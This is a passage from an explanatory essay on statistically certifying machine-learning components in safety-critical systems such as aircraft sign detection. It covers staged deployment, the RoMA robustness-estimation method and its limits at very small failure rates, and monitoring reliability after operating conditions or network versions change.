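3. Where the monitor intervened, reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. A safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary.
4. Count missed dangers and false alarms separately for each set of conditions.

For the braking system, an airport map and the aircraft's recorded position could supply the right answers. The detail in step 4 matters because, as Salako and Muhammad show, if a log records only that the software failed, and not how, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data cautiously.

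Manufacturers can expand deployment in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which a small deployment limits the early risk, and each period of safe operation supports a somewhat larger claim about the next. The scheme suits a warning system whose failures are minor. It is much harder to defend for an autonomous aircraft, because the people aboard during the early stages would bear a risk that nobody has yet shown to be acceptable.

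The remaining option is to loosen the budget itself. Butler and Finelli saw only two choices for the most critical software, loosening the requirement to a level that tests can reach or giving up measuring, and they liked neither. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could have a less strict requirement early in their service life, as an open political decision about acceptable risk. Designers can also keep a pilot or a conventional system in charge, so that the learned component's failures belong to a lower severity class. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini reject the fixed numerical limits that others had read into their work, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The reliability that engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

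### A proposed statistical certificate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators certify AI systems in two stages. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. Developers then estimate the failure probability with RoMA, a statistical tool that needs no access to the network's internals.

RoMA takes an image that the network classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a transformation, RoMA calculates how often a score would cross the failure threshold. An extended version averages the result over many images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. Levy and Perl illustrate the method with a car's emergency braking system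 and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. They present this as a proof of concept and leave validation on a real system for future work.

The method cannot show that a limit as small as 10⁻⁹ is met. With a margin of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 84,000 years to test at a million images per second. Using a normal distribution doesn't solve the problem, because a probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a point six standard deviations from the mean, where a test on a few thousand scores has no data. Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of exact results on small collision-avoidance networks. That is good agreement for common failures, but even a 0.1% error is a million times the limit.

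More computing would not solve two other problems. The limit is per hour, whereas RoMA gives a probability per altered image, and the example does not convert one into the other through encounters or a confirmation rule. RoMA also starts only from images the network gets right, so a sign detector with a recall of 50% could score very well if its correct answers were stable.

The proposal is more convincing as a way to measure sensitivity to noise, glare or scratches on the lens. This measurement could supply the part of the generalization error that Pai sets aside for disturbed images. Requiring the authority to publish the acceptable risk before testing begins is also sensible, whichever tool the developers use.

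### When conditions change after approval

Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. If an airline adds 20 airports in a snowy region, the 15,000 signs from its old network are no longer a random sample of the signs its aircraft will encounter. The test therefore no longer supports the reliability estimate for the expanded network, although the estimate might still be right.

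Monitoring in service can reveal large changes quickly. At the limit, the fleet of 100 aircraft would miss an average of 1.2 signs in ten days. If the airline investigated whenever it counted five or more misses in ten days, and misses were independent, fewer than 1% of ten-day periods would trigger a needless investigation. A tenfold rise in the miss rate would trigger an investigation in 99% of periods, but a doubling would do so in only about 10%. If one airport installed new signs that the network could not read, the airport map listed them, and the fleet passed six of them a day, the count would reach five on the first day.

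Counting failures does not work for stricter budgets. At the hazardous limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, the same fleet, flying 300,000 hours a year, would average one failure every 33 years. Even after a tenfold rise, it would average one about every three years. Engineers would have to watch for earlier evidence of a problem, such as the network finding each object in fewer images. The fleet collects 7,200 sign images a day, and a network with a recall of 0.9 misses the sign in about 720 of them. If recall fell to 0.88, it would miss the sign in about 864. That difference is about four standard deviations, even with a correlation of 0.1 between images of the same sign, so engineers could notice it within a day. They would know that conditions had changed, but not how many more signs the component would miss.

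The usual response would be to retrain the network on the new images, which creates a new version with no test record of its own. A correction can introduce new errors, so the evidence for the old version does not carry over automatically. Salako and Muhammad cite methods that give some credit for earlier operation if the developers can justify believing that the new version is at least as safe. For a network, the developers would need to check this scene by scene, because retraining on snow-covered signs can change its answers on clean ones. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns against assuming that a failure rate will keep falling because it fell with each past version.
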